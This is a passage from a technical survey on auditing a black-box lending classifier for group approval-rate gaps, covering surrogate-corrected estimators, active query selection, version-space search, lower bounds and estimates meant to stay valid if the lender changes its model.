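More coordination did not help. In a second arrangement, the team agreed beforehand to take the same number of labels from every combination of attributes. With two members, this worked about as well as simple sharing. But five yes-or-no attributes form 32 combinations, and the largest get far too few labels for their share of the population. On the census data, the average error rose when the fifth member joined, while simple sharing kept improving. With five members using simple sharing, it hardly mattered whether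 each person split their own labels equally or drew them at random.

The theory behind these results assumes that the attributes are independent, which real attributes rarely are. A member who takes half their labels from married people will over-represent whichever marital status is rarer. If marital status is related to both gender and approval, the shared labels will distort the estimated gender gap. The team can correct for this by recording the probability of choosing each input and weighting the labels accordingly.

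### Correcting a surrogate's predictions

The same weights allow an auditor to choose inputs unevenly within a group. Random draws spend many labels on answers that the auditor could have guessed, such as the approval of a rich applicant with no debts. A surrogate is a model that the auditor trains to make these guesses. Its predictions cost almost nothing, so the auditor can have one for every input in the pool. They can't simply report the gap in the predictions, though, because the surrogate may be wrong more often about one group than the other. They can instead take the predictions as a first guess and use the labels to measure how wrong it is. (*Audit Me If You Can* uses surrogates to bound the gap instead.)

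To do this, write the gap in the pool as a weighted sum of the model's decisions:

Δ = Σ gi yi.

Here yi is 1 if the model approves input i and 0 if it refuses, and gi is 1/N1 for members of group 1 and −1/N0 for members of group 0. In the lender's file, each approval in group 1 adds 1/800 and each approval in group 0 subtracts 1/200. Let si be the surrogate's prediction and qi the probability that the auditor queries the input. The corrected estimate is

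Δ̂ = Σ gi si + Σ gi (yi − si)/qi,

where the first sum covers the whole pool and the second only the queried inputs.

The auditor includes an input in the second sum with probability qi and divides its correction by qi. The input's average contribution is therefore qi × (yi − si)/qi = yi − si. Adding the prediction si gives yi, so the estimate is unbiased no matter how uneven the sampling or how poor the surrogate. If the auditor queries one in ten inputs of some kind, dividing by qi means each queried input counts as ten. This method is called inverse-probability weighting and dates back to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

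*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) develops this estimator for averages and many other quantities. If every member of a group is equally likely to be selected, the estimator becomes prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023). *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) extends the estimator to averages over pairs of inputs, the form a ranking disparity would take.

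The argument requires that every input the surrogate might be wrong about has some chance of being selected, and that the auditor fixes both si and qi before seeing yi. The auditor can easily break the second condition by accident, for example by training the surrogate on the same labels they use for the correction. The surrogate may then memorise those labels, in which case every correction is zero and the estimate equals the surrogate's own gap.

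If the auditor decides independently whether to query each input, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Δ̂) = Σ gi² (yi − si)² (1/qi − 1).

Inputs that the surrogate predicts correctly contribute nothing to the estimate's error. This applies only to the gap in the pool. Estimating the gap for future applicants adds further error, which a surrogate can't reduce.

Weighting without a surrogate can increase the variance. With an equal split and a large pool, setting every si to zero gives the lender's auditor a variance of 2.2/n, more than twice the 0.98/n of simple averages, because the number of labels in each group now varies by chance and the weighted sum varies with it. Even predicting one half for every applicant reduces the variance to 1.0/n.

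Suppose the surrogate gives yes-or-no predictions and is correct for 90% of the inputs in each group. The squared error (yi − si)² is then 1 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest. With an equal split and random queries within each group, the variance is 0.1/(n/2) + 0.1/(n/2) = 0.4/n. The auditor needs 0.4/0.98, or roughly two-fifths, of the labels that simple averages would need for the same variance.

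| Surrogate | Variance | Labels for a 95% margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple averages) | 0.98/n | 1,510 |
| Right 75% of the time | 1.00/n | 1,540 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.40/n | 610 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.20/n | 310 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.04/n | 60 |

The budget n is still in the denominator, so the square-root law still holds for a fixed surrogate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar formula for samples of fixed size. That formula subtracts the square of the surrogate's average bias from its error rate, so the surrogate's errors add slightly less uncertainty to the estimate when they mostly go in one direction.

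For this lender, a surrogate that is right less than about 75% of the time is worse than none. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the surrogate predict probabilities instead of yes or no. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning for example that the model approves 70% of the inputs with a prediction of 0.7, the expected squared error can't exceed the variance of the labels.

The last row of the table is too optimistic. With 60 labels and a surrogate that errs 1% of the time, more than half of audits would find no errors. The interval would then have zero width, as the Wald interval does when a sample contains no approvals. The same problem arises when people use language models to grade other AI systems and correct the grades with a few human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse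 than classical methods when labels are very scarce. Its software therefore requires at least 15 human labels, which seems low for a surrogate that rarely errs.

### Which inputs to query

The auditor controls the probabilities qi, which have to add up to the budget. Let ri be the expected squared error of the surrogate's prediction for input i. For a yes-or-no prediction, this is the probability that it is wrong. The variance is smallest when

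qi is proportional to |gi| √ri.

Zrnic and Candès derive this rule for a simple average, where all the weights are equal. For the gap, |gi| is four times as large in the lender's group 0 as in group 1. If the surrogate is equally reliable for both groups, the 200 members of group 0 together get as many labels as the 800 members of group 1. If the surrogate only predicts each group's approval rate, √ri equals σ and the rule becomes Neyman allocation. The rule therefore determines both how to divide labels between groups and how to choose members within them. It no longer works for an auditor who wants to estimate several gaps from one budget, because each gap has its own weights. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes dividing labels across many related tasks as a remaining challenge.

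Suppose the 90%-accurate surrogate is wrong on 2.5% of the clear cases, which make up four-fifths of each group, and on 40% of the borderline cases. The borderline error rate is 16 times as high, so the auditor should query borderline cases with four times the probability. Half of the labels then go to borderline cases, though they are only a fifth of the pool. The variance falls from 0.40/n to 0.26/n, and the auditor needs about 390 labels instead of 610 for a margin of 0.05.

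An auditor who chose inputs this way and then averaged the labels without reweighting them would get the wrong answer. Suppose the model approves half of the borderline cases in both groups, and the gap of 0.10 comes entirely from the clear cases, where it approves 62.5% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. If half the labels came from borderline cases, the unweighted approval rates would be about 56% and 50%, and the gap would appear to be 0.06. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the auditor more confident in this figure. Here the mistake hides over a third of the gap, but it would exaggerate the gap if the model treated the groups unequally only in borderline cases.

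Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, show the same distortion when people estimate a model's error rate by testing it on the inputs where it is least certain. Their correction suits a fixed budget better than independent decisions about each input, which produce a varying number of labels. The auditor draws inputs one at a time without replacement. Suppose a group has N members and will get M labels, and the auditor chooses the m-th input with probability q from those that remain. They multiply its label by

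1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

and average the results. If all remaining inputs are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1), every multiplier is 1, and the result is an ordinary average. An input with twice the usual chance of selection gets a multiplier of about one half when M is small compared with N. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine these weights with a surrogate correction and prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples.

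These corrections keep the estimate right on average, but the estimate from a single audit can still be far off. If the surrogate is confidently wrong about an input, the auditor is unlikely to query it. If they do, the correction divides by the tiny probability of choosing that input, so one label can change the estimate greatly. Kossen and colleagues found that a neural network's uncertainty underestimated the loss on some of its mistakes by orders of magnitude. In one of their experiments, using that uncertainty to choose inputs was worse than choosing at random.

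Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing the chosen probabilities with uniform ones, often in equal parts. With an equal mix, every input has at least half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, so the variance can be at most about twice that of random queries with the same surrogate. In the example with borderline cases, mixing raises the number of labels from about 390 to 430, which seems worth the protection. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes estimating how reliable the surrogate's confidence is and setting the mixture accordingly.

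### How much surrogates save in practice

In the experiments of Zrnic and Candès, most of the saving in labels came from the surrogate's predictions, and less came from the choice of inputs. They used a survey taken after the 2020 American presidential election to estimate the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. Their method needed over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without a surrogate, but only about 25% fewer than random queries with the same surrogate. These figures exclude the labels used to train the surrogate, which came from half of the survey data. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would also need training labels, unless they could get them from an earlier audit.

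Kossen and colleagues report that active testing needed about a quarter of the usual labels on simpler image datasets and about half on a harder one. Gao and Gronsbell cut the variance of their fairness estimates by about 50% in two audits, one of medical records and one of medical images. They predict the missing true outcomes with a regression that always includes the audited model's score and decision as inputs, so the estimate approaches the correct value even if the regression has the wrong form. An older method without this protection could give very precise but biased results.

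These savings don't carry over directly to a parity audit. Gao and Gronsbell, like Kossen and colleagues, reduced the number of true outcomes they needed, whereas a black-box auditor has to reduce the number of model decisions needed. The formulas are the same, but the savings depend on how well the surrogate predicts the scarce quantity. A model's decisions may well be easier to predict than whether someone will repay a loan, since a deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input.

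If the auditor has no earlier data, they can train the surrogate as the labels come in. The estimate stays unbiased as long as each prediction and query probability depends only on earlier labels. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that repeated retraining can be worth the extra computation when labels are the main expense. Zrnic and Candès started with a surrogate trained on only ten survey responses. When they kept it fixed, choosing inputs by its uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random. When they retrained it after every 100 responses, they needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than with random queries and the original surrogate. As the surrogate improves, the margin can also shrink faster than the square-root law predicts. How much faster depends on how quickly the surrogate learns to imitate the model.

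## Using a known model family to need fewer labels

An auditor who knows the model family can sometimes deduce the model's decisions with certainty, whereas a surrogate's predictions have to be checked using some of the labels. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off, but doesn't know the cut-off. If the model approves an applicant with an income of $40,000, it must also approve everyone who earns more, so the auditor doesn't need labels for them.

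### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose group 1 has 1,000 applicants, ranked by income from lowest to highest, and the auditor already knows every decision in group 0. The model could approve any number of people in group 1 from 0 to 1,000, so there are 1,001 possible classifiers. The auditor wants to know the gap to within ε = 0.05.

The version space is the set of classifiers in the family that agree with every label so far. The gap range, which Yan and Zhang call the μ-diameter, is the largest Δ in the version space minus the smallest. Once the gap range is 2ε or less, the auditor can report the midpoint between the largest and smallest Δ, which is within ε of the true Δ whichever of these classifiers the lender uses.

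Here the gap range starts at 1 and has to fall to 0.10. The auditor first queries the applicant at rank 500. An approval means the cut-off is at or below that rank, and a refusal means it is above, so either answer rules out half of the classifiers and reduces the range to 0.5. Three more queries, each in the middle of the remaining ranks, reduce it to 0.25, then 0.125, then about 0.063, so four queries are enough. The auditor still can't tell which of about 60 classifiers the lender uses, but they all have nearly the same gap.

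Three queries could not guarantee this. They have only eight possible combinations of answers, and at most 101 classifiers can be consistent with each combination if their gaps are to lie within 0.10 of each other. The eight combinations therefore cover at most 808 of the 1,001 classifiers.

The saving comes partly from knowing the family and partly from choosing the queries. The table shows the two effects separately for a very large group. The figures for random labels are for 95% confidence, and those in the second column apply to a model that approves half the group. Binary search needs no confidence level because it has no probability of failure.

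| Error (ε) | Random labels, family unknown | Random labels, family known | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 384 | 47 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 38,400 | 470 | 7 |
| 0.0005 | 3.8 million | 4,700 | 10 |

With a known model family and labels for a random sample, the cut-off must lie between the highest-ranked refusal and the lowest-ranked approval. The distance between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n error of a simple average. Binary search halves the range with every query, so a tenfold gain in precision takes only three or four more queries.

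### The best deterministic strategy

Yan and Zhang extend this kind of search to any finite family. They define a function, Cost, which gives the number of queries that an auditor with version space V still needs in the worst case. If the gap range of V is at most 2ε, then Cost(V) = 0. Otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after label y on input x).

This describes a game in which the auditor picks each input x to minimize the total number of queries, and an opponent picks the label y to maximize it. The opponent may give any label that at least one classifier in V would give. Each query adds 1 to Cost, and the game continues with the smaller version space. For the 1,001 cut-offs, Cost is 4.

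An auditor who always makes the choice that attains the minimum needs at most Cost(family) queries. No deterministic strategy (one that never uses chance) has a better worst case. If an auditor makes fewer than Cost(family) queries, the opponent can answer in a way that leaves the final gap range above 2ε, meaning that two of the remaining classifiers have gaps more than 2ε apart. These two classifiers agree on every query, so the auditor reports the same number for both, and that number is wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

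Yan and Zhang prove that Cost is at most of order ln(K)/ε² for a family of K classifiers. This holds because a random sample of that many inputs from each group has a positive probability of giving a good estimate for all K classifiers at once. Some set of inputs that does this must therefore exist, and a deterministic auditor can query it.

The factor ln(K) can make the best deterministic strategy far worse than random sampling. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 members, the family allows every possible pattern of decisions among them, and ε = 0.25. Then no person's label determines anyone else's. If the model refuses everyone a deterministic auditor asks about, the auditor must query 500 people before the range of possible gaps narrows to 0.50. A random sample of 24 people gives the same precision with 90% probability. For a group of a million, the deterministic auditor needs 500,000 labels and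 the random sample still needs only 24. The difference arises because the lender could predict a deterministic list and use a model that refuses exactly the people on it, but can't prepare for a random list that hasn't been drawn yet. The longer deterministic list does guarantee the precision, and its estimate stays valid if the lender later switches to another model in the family that agrees with every label.

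Computing Cost is usually impractical. Suppose the true model refuses everyone, and each alternative in the family approves a different set of applicants. To rule out all the alternatives, the auditor needs a list that includes at least one person from each of those sets. Finding the shortest such list is the set-cover problem, which is known to be hard. Yan and Zhang use this connection to show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute Cost to within a factor of 0.3 ln(K).

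They also propose a randomised algorithm that avoids computing Cost. It guesses a model, then looks for the classifiers with the largest and smallest Δ among those that agree with the guess on the inputs selected so far. It keeps adding inputs on which these two classifiers disagree with the guess, until the largest and smallest Δ differ by at most 2ε, and then queries the selected inputs. If the labels match the guess, the audit ends. Otherwise, the algorithm makes a new guess.

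The number of queries is at most on the order of the product of Cost, the number of wrong guesses, and two logarithms, one involving the size of the family and the other the number of inputs. In the cut-off example, this product is over 3,000 queries for a group of only 1,000 people, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for very large pools, though the algorithm may need far fewer queries than the guarantee allows. *Audit Me If You Can* applies the idea of a shrinking version space to language models, using a family of neural networks in place of the unknown family.

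### Learning the model in order to audit it

The auditor could also learn the whole model and then compute its gap. Active learning is the study of how to learn a model from few labels. A simple method called CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, goes through random inputs and queries an input only if the classifiers that fit all the labels so far disagree on it. Otherwise, its label is already certain.

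How many labels this saves depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks, which is measured by the disagreement coefficient, θ. To calculate θ, we start with a classifier and every other member of the family that differs from it on at most a share r of the population. We then find the share of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers disagree and divide it by r. θ is the largest value of this ratio over all classifiers in the family and all r no smaller than the target error. For income cut-offs, θ is 2 because the cut-off can move by a share r of the population in either direction.

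Suppose that every remaining classifier differs from the true one on at most a share r of inputs. Halving r takes on the order of ln(K)/r random inputs. But the classifiers disagree on at most a share θr of them, so the auditor pays for only about θ ln(K) labels. Each halving costs about the same, and the number of halvings grows as ln(1/ε). The total is of order

θ × ln(K) × ln(1/ε).

Yan and Zhang prove that Cost is never above this order, so their optimal strategy is at least roughly as good as CAL. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) gives the same two conditions for a logarithmic number of labels. The disagreement coefficient must be bounded, and the family must contain a classifier that makes no mistakes. For an audit, the second condition means that the lender's model itself must be in the family.

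The coefficient also depends on the population. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a population spread evenly over a sphere, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) puts it within a factor of 4 of π√d when the target error is small, where d is the number of features. With ten features, the coefficient would be between about 2.5 and 40, so active learning should work well.

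Other populations require many more queries. If 49 equally common kinds of applicant have two features that place them around a circle, a straight line can separate any one kind from the other 48. So even if the model refuses every applicant queried so far, it could still approve one of the remaining kinds. Each kind makes up just over 2% of the group, so with ε = 0.01 a deterministic auditor may have to query all 49, compared with six for an income cut-off.

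A family's star number is the largest number of inputs it can isolate in this way. It is infinite for linear classifiers, even with two features. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) shows that the star number equals the worst value of the disagreement coefficient over all populations. An auditor who knows the family but not the population therefore can't assume that a logarithmic number of labels will be enough.

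### How accurately the auditor must learn the model

A learned model that rarely disagrees with the lender's model must have nearly the same gap. Suppose the two disagree on a share a of all applicants, and the smaller group makes up a share s of the population. Yan and Zhang show that the learned model's gap then differs from the lender's by at most a/s. The worst case occurs when all the disagreements fall in the smaller group and go in the same direction.

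In the lender's case, group 0 makes up 20% of applicants. To know the gap to within 0.01, the auditor has to learn the model well enough to be wrong about at most 0.2% of applicants. If group 0 made up only 1%, the limit would be 0.01%, or one applicant in 10,000. A method that halves its error every few labels would need four or five more halvings to meet this limit, which is 20 times as strict. Learning from labels for randomly chosen applicants, where the error shrinks as 1/n, would take about 20 times as many labels.

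The auditor can avoid most of these extra labels by learning from a population reweighted so that each group has half the weight. The share s is then one half, and an error rate of ε/2 is enough however small the minority is. The new weights may change the disagreement coefficient, but there is no obvious reason for it to usually get worse.

Learning the model can still be more than an audit requires. If a learned model wrongly approves ten people in a group and wrongly refuses ten others in the same group, the errors cancel and its gap is correct. Yan and Zhang therefore ask whether measuring disagreement about the gap could replace measuring disagreement about individual decisions.

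Ajarra and Basu take up this question in their work on bias probes, where the auditor submits one applicant from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions. In one example with linear classifiers, using such pairs reduces the star number from infinity to 3. However, each applicant in the example has a single fixed partner, and they show that the star number is infinite again if the auditor can pair applicants freely. The example proves that auditing can be easier than learning, but it gives little idea of how often that happens.

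### Linear models with Gaussian groups

Yan and Zhang give a complete algorithm for one realistic kind of lender's model, a linear classifier with d features. They assume that each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance the auditor knows, and that the auditor can query any combination of feature values, even one that no real applicant has.

The algorithm estimates each group's approval rate to within ε/2. It first rescales the features so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in that group and none is correlated with another. The rescaled model is still linear, and it approves when

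a1z1 + a2z2 + … + adzd + b ≥ 0.

The group's approval rate then depends only on whether the model approves the average applicant, who is at the origin, and on the distance r from that applicant to the boundary between approval and refusal. The rate is Φ(r) if the model approves the average applicant and Φ(−r) if it refuses them, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The auditor finds r as follows.

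1. Query the average applicant. The answer tells the auditor which side of the boundary the origin is on.
2. For each feature, query two inputs that are average in everything else but lie far out in opposite directions, at √(2d ln(2/ε)) standard deviations. If the two answers match for every feature, the boundary is so far away that the model approves almost everyone or almost no one in the group, and the algorithm stops.
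3. Otherwise, repeat the test much further out. If a feature's two answers still match, it has too little influence to matter, and the auditor drops it.
4. For each remaining feature, use binary search to find the point mi at which the boundary crosses that feature's axis.
5. Combine the crossing points to get the distance: 1/r² = 1/m1² + 1/m2² + … .

The formula in the last step holds because the boundary crosses axis i at mi = −b/ai. Each term 1/mi² is therefore ai²/b². The terms sum to the squared length of the weight vector divided by b², which is 1/r². Suppose there are two features, the model approves the average applicant, and the boundary crosses the axes 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations from the origin. Then r is 0.24 and the approval rate is Φ(0.24), or about 59%.

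With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first three steps take up to 41 queries per group. Each of the ten binary searches takes 24 more, so the maximum for both groups is 2 × (41 + 240) = 562. Random sampling needs about 38,000 labels for the same margin in the running example. The number of queries grows as d ln(d/ε), so the advantage over random sampling increases with the precision the auditor wants. The table gives the maximum for both groups combined.

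| Method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, 10 features | 480 | 560 | 660 |
| Algorithm, 100 features | 6,600 | 7,200 | 8,400 |
| Algorithm, 1,000 features | 82,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Random labels | 1,500 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |

The random labels give only 95% confidence, while the algorithm's guarantee is certain if its assumptions hold. Even so, random sampling needs fewer labels when the model has many features and the auditor can tolerate a moderate error. A sensible auditor would first calculate how many labels each method needs, then use the one that needs fewer.

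### Why a large family helps so little

Using whichever of the two methods needs fewer labels requires on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can improve on this order in general, even if it chooses its queries adaptively and uses randomness.

Yan and Zhang's general result uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a model family is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of decisions. For linear classifiers with k features, it is k + 1. For any family with a large VC dimension d, Yan and Zhang construct a population and a model for which an auditor with too few labels gets an estimate of the gap that is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8.

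The proof starts from d inputs on which the family allows every pattern of decisions. One input makes up one whole group, and its decision is fixed. The others are equally common members of the second group, and a separate coin toss sets the model's decision on each of them. The coin lands on "approve" with probability either slightly below or slightly above one half, and these two cases lead to gaps more than 2ε apart.

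The auditor has to work out which coin was used. Each label is a separate toss, so it gives no information about the other inputs beyond evidence about which coin was used, and choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help. Telling apart two coins whose biases differ by about ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. The number d also matters because the auditor could instead query all d inputs and know the answer exactly.

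This result describes how the number of labels needed grows, but its constant is too small to use for planning. The proof rules out only budgets below min(d, 1/ε²)/2,400, which is about four labels when the family is very large and ε = 0.01. The real requirement in the coin example must be far higher, because the auditor can hardly do better than average the tosses, which takes about 9,600 labels for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence.

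Yan and Zhang prove a similar bound for linear models when one group is Gaussian and everyone in the other is identical. Their proof draws the model's weights at random from one of two distributions, which differ slightly in the weights' typical size. The argument still works if the auditor sees the exact score for every query instead of a yes or no. Exact scores therefore wouldn't remove the dependence on min(d, 1/ε²), although they could let the auditor avoid the binary searches.

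In their work on model updates, Ajarra and Basu argue that the VC dimension is too coarse for parity audits, because it counts patterns separately even when they treat the two groups in the same way. Merging such patterns reduces the count from eight to five for linear classifiers with two features. Their own measure, the SP dimension, gives a label requirement of order SP/ε². This can be more than random sampling needs, because their auditor has the harder task of finding a replacement model with the same gap in a given family. The measure doesn't reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the gap alone.

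For a large neural network, these results mean that knowing the family is nearly useless by itself. With ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000, while the VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is typically in the millions or more. Without further structure, random sampling is close to the best possible method. But real networks tend to treat similar applicants alike and don't decide at random, and a surrogate can exploit this regularity.

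### When the assumptions fail

The Gaussian algorithm requires that the auditor be allowed to query extreme inputs. With ten features and ε = 0.01, its third step tests points about 31,000 standard deviations from the mean. If incomes had a standard deviation of $20,000, the auditor would have to ask about someone who earns $620 million and someone who loses as much. Many systems would reject such an application or cap the values, and a company could easily recognise it as an audit query.

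The extreme distance covers the worst case. If a group's approval rate is between 16% and 84%, about 32 standard deviations would give the same precision. That is still far beyond most real applicants, and some features, such as a yes-or-no answer about owning a home, can't vary that way. CAL queries only inputs drawn from the population, so it suits auditors who must use real applications.

The population is also rarely Gaussian. Incomes are skewed and many features are categorical, so an auditor could locate the boundary perfectly and still get the wrong approval rates from Φ. It would be safer to apply the learned rule to a file of real applicants and count the approvals. But even if the auditor knew the model perfectly, the file would need about 19,000 applicants from each group to estimate the gap among future applicants to within 0.01.

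The most dangerous assumption is that the classifier fits the chosen family exactly. Suppose the lender in the cut-off example approves applicants from rank 401 to rank 800 and refuses the top 200 because it suspects them of inflating their incomes. The true approval rate is 40%. Binary search would find an approval at rank 500, refusals at 250 and 375, and another approval at 438. The auditor would conclude that the cut-off lies between 376 and 438 and report an approval rate of about 59%. The error is nearly four times the guaranteed maximum of 0.05, yet all four labels are consistent with a single cut-off.

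Small departures from the family can matter too. Suppose the best linear classifier disagrees with the lender's model on only 1% of applicants. If those are all people in group 0 whom the lender refuses and the linear classifier approves, they make up 5% of that group. The estimated gap would then be off by 0.05, the regulator's entire tolerance.

More labels can't remove an error that comes from the family itself, and learning also becomes more expensive. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) covers a class of populations that includes the Gaussian. If the best classifier in the family has error rate ν, getting within ε of that rate takes on the order of

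d^(3/2) × (ln²(1/ε) + (ν/ε)²)

labels, apart from logarithmic factors. With ν = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the two terms in brackets are about 21 and 25. With ε = 0.001 they are about 48 and 2,500, so the requirement again grows almost as fast as 1/ε².

Experiments can make these methods look better than they would in practice if the researchers choose a family that contains the model. Ajarra and Basu report that the error could fall to essentially zero when they recovered the model from a finite list of candidates, but a regulator wouldn't normally have such a list.

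A few random labels can reveal a badly wrong model family. In the cut-off example, the auditor's conclusion is wrong for at least a fifth of the group, so if they check it on 20 random applicants, the chance that all 20 labels match is at most about 1%. A smaller departure is harder to detect, but the auditor can guard against it by treating the learned classifier as a surrogate and correcting it with random labels. If the surrogate is correct for 99% of each group, roughly 1,500 random labels give a margin of 0.01, compared with 38,000 without the surrogate.

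## Estimates that remain valid if the model is changed

An auditor's estimate may describe a model that the lender no longer uses. A lender may replace its model soon after an audit because its data has grown, its market has become more volatile, or it wants a simpler model that staff can explain. Ajarra and Basu, in their work on model updates, add that a thorough audit can take months, so the model may change before the auditor has finished. A lender might also change its model to game the audit. Yan and Zhang cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company gaming its tests.

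### A guarantee that covers later models

Yan and Zhang propose a stronger guarantee called manipulation-proof estimation. Let S be the set of inputs that the auditor queried. The reported gap Δ̂ must satisfy

|Δ(h) − Δ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h in the family that gives the same answers as the audited model on all of S. If the lender switches to any of these models, the reported gap is still within ε of the truth.

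These models make up the version space, so the auditor can give the guarantee whenever their gaps span a range of at most 2ε, by reporting the midpoint of that range. Binary search for an income cut-off stops only once the range is that small, so it provides the guarantee without extra queries.

The guarantee no longer holds if the new model comes from outside the family or changes even one audited answer. A lender that replaces a linear model with a neural network leaves the family, and almost any retrained model will probably change a few answers. The auditor can check the answers by sending S again, but that uses as many labels as the first audit. The applicants also have to stay the same, since Δ depends on them as well as on the model.

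### What the guarantee costs

Yan and Zhang use the previous section's example to prove two separate results. In that example, ε is 0.25 and the family allows every pattern of decisions among the 1,000 members of group 1. Every model in the family refuses all of group 0, so the gap equals group 1's approval rate.

Twenty-four random labels are enough to estimate the gap of the current model alone. But if all 24 answers are refusals, another model in the family refuses the same 24 people and approves the other 976, so its gap is 0.976. To exclude such models, the auditor has to label half of the group (500 people). Choosing them at random doesn't reduce this number, because the guarantee has to hold for every model that is still consistent with the labels after the auditor has chosen whom to label.

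The other result, from the previous section, is that an auditor who never uses randomness may need 500 labels even for the current model alone.

| How the auditor chooses inputs | Labels to estimate the current model's gap | Labels to cover every model that fits the answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 (90% confidence) | 500 |
| By a deterministic rule | 500 | 500 |

The bottom row has the same number twice because a deterministic auditor's estimate is automatically manipulation-proof if it is always within ε of the truth. The auditor reports the same gap for all models that give the same answers to its queries, so that number must be within ε of the true gap for each of them. Someone who only wants to know the current gap has no reason to spend labels on this guarantee.

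A more precise estimate also requires more labels. In this family, the auditor has to label a share 1 − 2ε of group 1, which is 900 of the 1,000 people when ε is 0.05.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the gap could still grow if the lender may use any model at all that repeats the audited answers. Let W be the number of decisions in the pool whose reversal would widen the gap. These are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other one. After n labels, the gap could still grow by at least

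(W − n) / (size of the larger group),

and this is the exact figure when the groups are equally large.

In the lender's file of 1,000 applications, the model refuses 320 people in group 1 and approves 100 in group 0, so W is 420. With 200 labels, the possible growth is at least 220/800, or 0.275, which would take the gap from 0.10 to 0.375. To reach this minimum, the auditor would have to use every label on one of those 420 decisions, which would require knowing the answers in advance. With 100 random labels from each group, the gap could grow by about 0.60. Using all 200 labels on group 0 would reduce this to 0.40, but without labels from group 1, the auditor couldn't estimate that group's approval rate or the gap. Verma and colleagues find a similar conflict in general, with larger possible growth when the same labels also have to give an accurate estimate.

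The guarantee depends on the share of the pool that the auditor labels. Limiting the growth to 0.05 takes at least 380 labels in this file, and at least 380,000 in a similar file of a million applications. So without a restricted model family, the guarantee is realistic only for small pools.

### An algorithm for large families

When the auditor does know the family, they can use Yan and Zhang's randomised algorithm, which avoids computing Cost, the number of queries that the best deterministic strategy needs in the worst case. The algorithm uses two programs, the first of which is a learner that proposes a model from the labels so far and makes at most M mistakes before it has learned the right answers. For a family of K models, a learner that takes a majority vote among the models that fit the labels so far makes at most log2(K) mistakes, since each mistake rules out at least half of them.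 The second program searches the family for the model with the largest or smallest Δ among those that give specified answers on specified inputs.

In each round, the learner proposes a model, and the search program helps build a list of inputs whose labels would determine the gap to within ε if the proposal were right. The auditor uses no labels until the list is complete. If all the labels then match the proposal, the auditor reports the midpoint of the remaining gap range. Otherwise, the learner receives the labels and proposes another model.

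Suppose the learner proposes an income cut-off at rank 500 out of 1,000, and ε is 0.05. If the proposal is right, the applicants at ranks 450 and 550 are enough to estimate the gap to within ε. If the model refuses the first and approves the second, the audit ends, even if the real cut-off is 470. If the real cut-off is 700, the model refuses the applicant at rank 550, and the learner has to search for the cut-off at higher ranks.

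To build the list, the algorithm gives every input a small weight and a random threshold. The search program then finds the models with the largest and smallest Δ among those that agree with the proposal on the list so far. If these two values of Δ differ by more than 2ε, the algorithm repeatedly doubles the weights of the inputs on which either model disagrees with the proposal, until those weights add up to more than 1. It then adds to the list every input whose weight has reached its threshold. It repeats the search and the update until the two values differ by at most 2ε. An input that could rule out many extreme models gains weight repeatedly, so the algorithm is likely to select it early.

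With failure probability α and an audit pool of N inputs, the number of queries is at most of order

Cost × M × ln(KM/α) × ln(N).

There are at most M unsuccessful rounds. In each round, some list of at most Cost inputs would determine the gap, and the two logarithms limit how much longer the algorithm's list can be. Yan and Zhang note that these logarithms are close to the best possible for an efficient method that has to cover the extreme models as they appear.

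The failure probability applies to the number of queries. Once the true model and the proposal agree on the whole list, the same models match both on the list, and the gaps of those models lie within 2ε of each other. The proposal can still be wrong about many other applicants.

### Early experiments

Yan and Zhang tested the algorithm on two logistic regression models. One used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, with white and non-white defendants as the groups. The other used the Student Performance data on secondary-school students, with female and male students as the groups. They compared the algorithm with random sampling and with the active-learning method CAL, running 50 repetitions at each budget of 20, 50, 80, 100 and 120 labels.

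The algorithm left the narrowest gap range at every budget on both datasets. CAL was generally as good as random sampling or better. The algorithm's result is encouraging, but the measure favoured it because it chooses its queries specifically to shrink the gap range. The researchers also had to approximate the search for the extreme models by penalising disagreement with the labels. If that search missed a more extreme model, the true range would be wider than reported.

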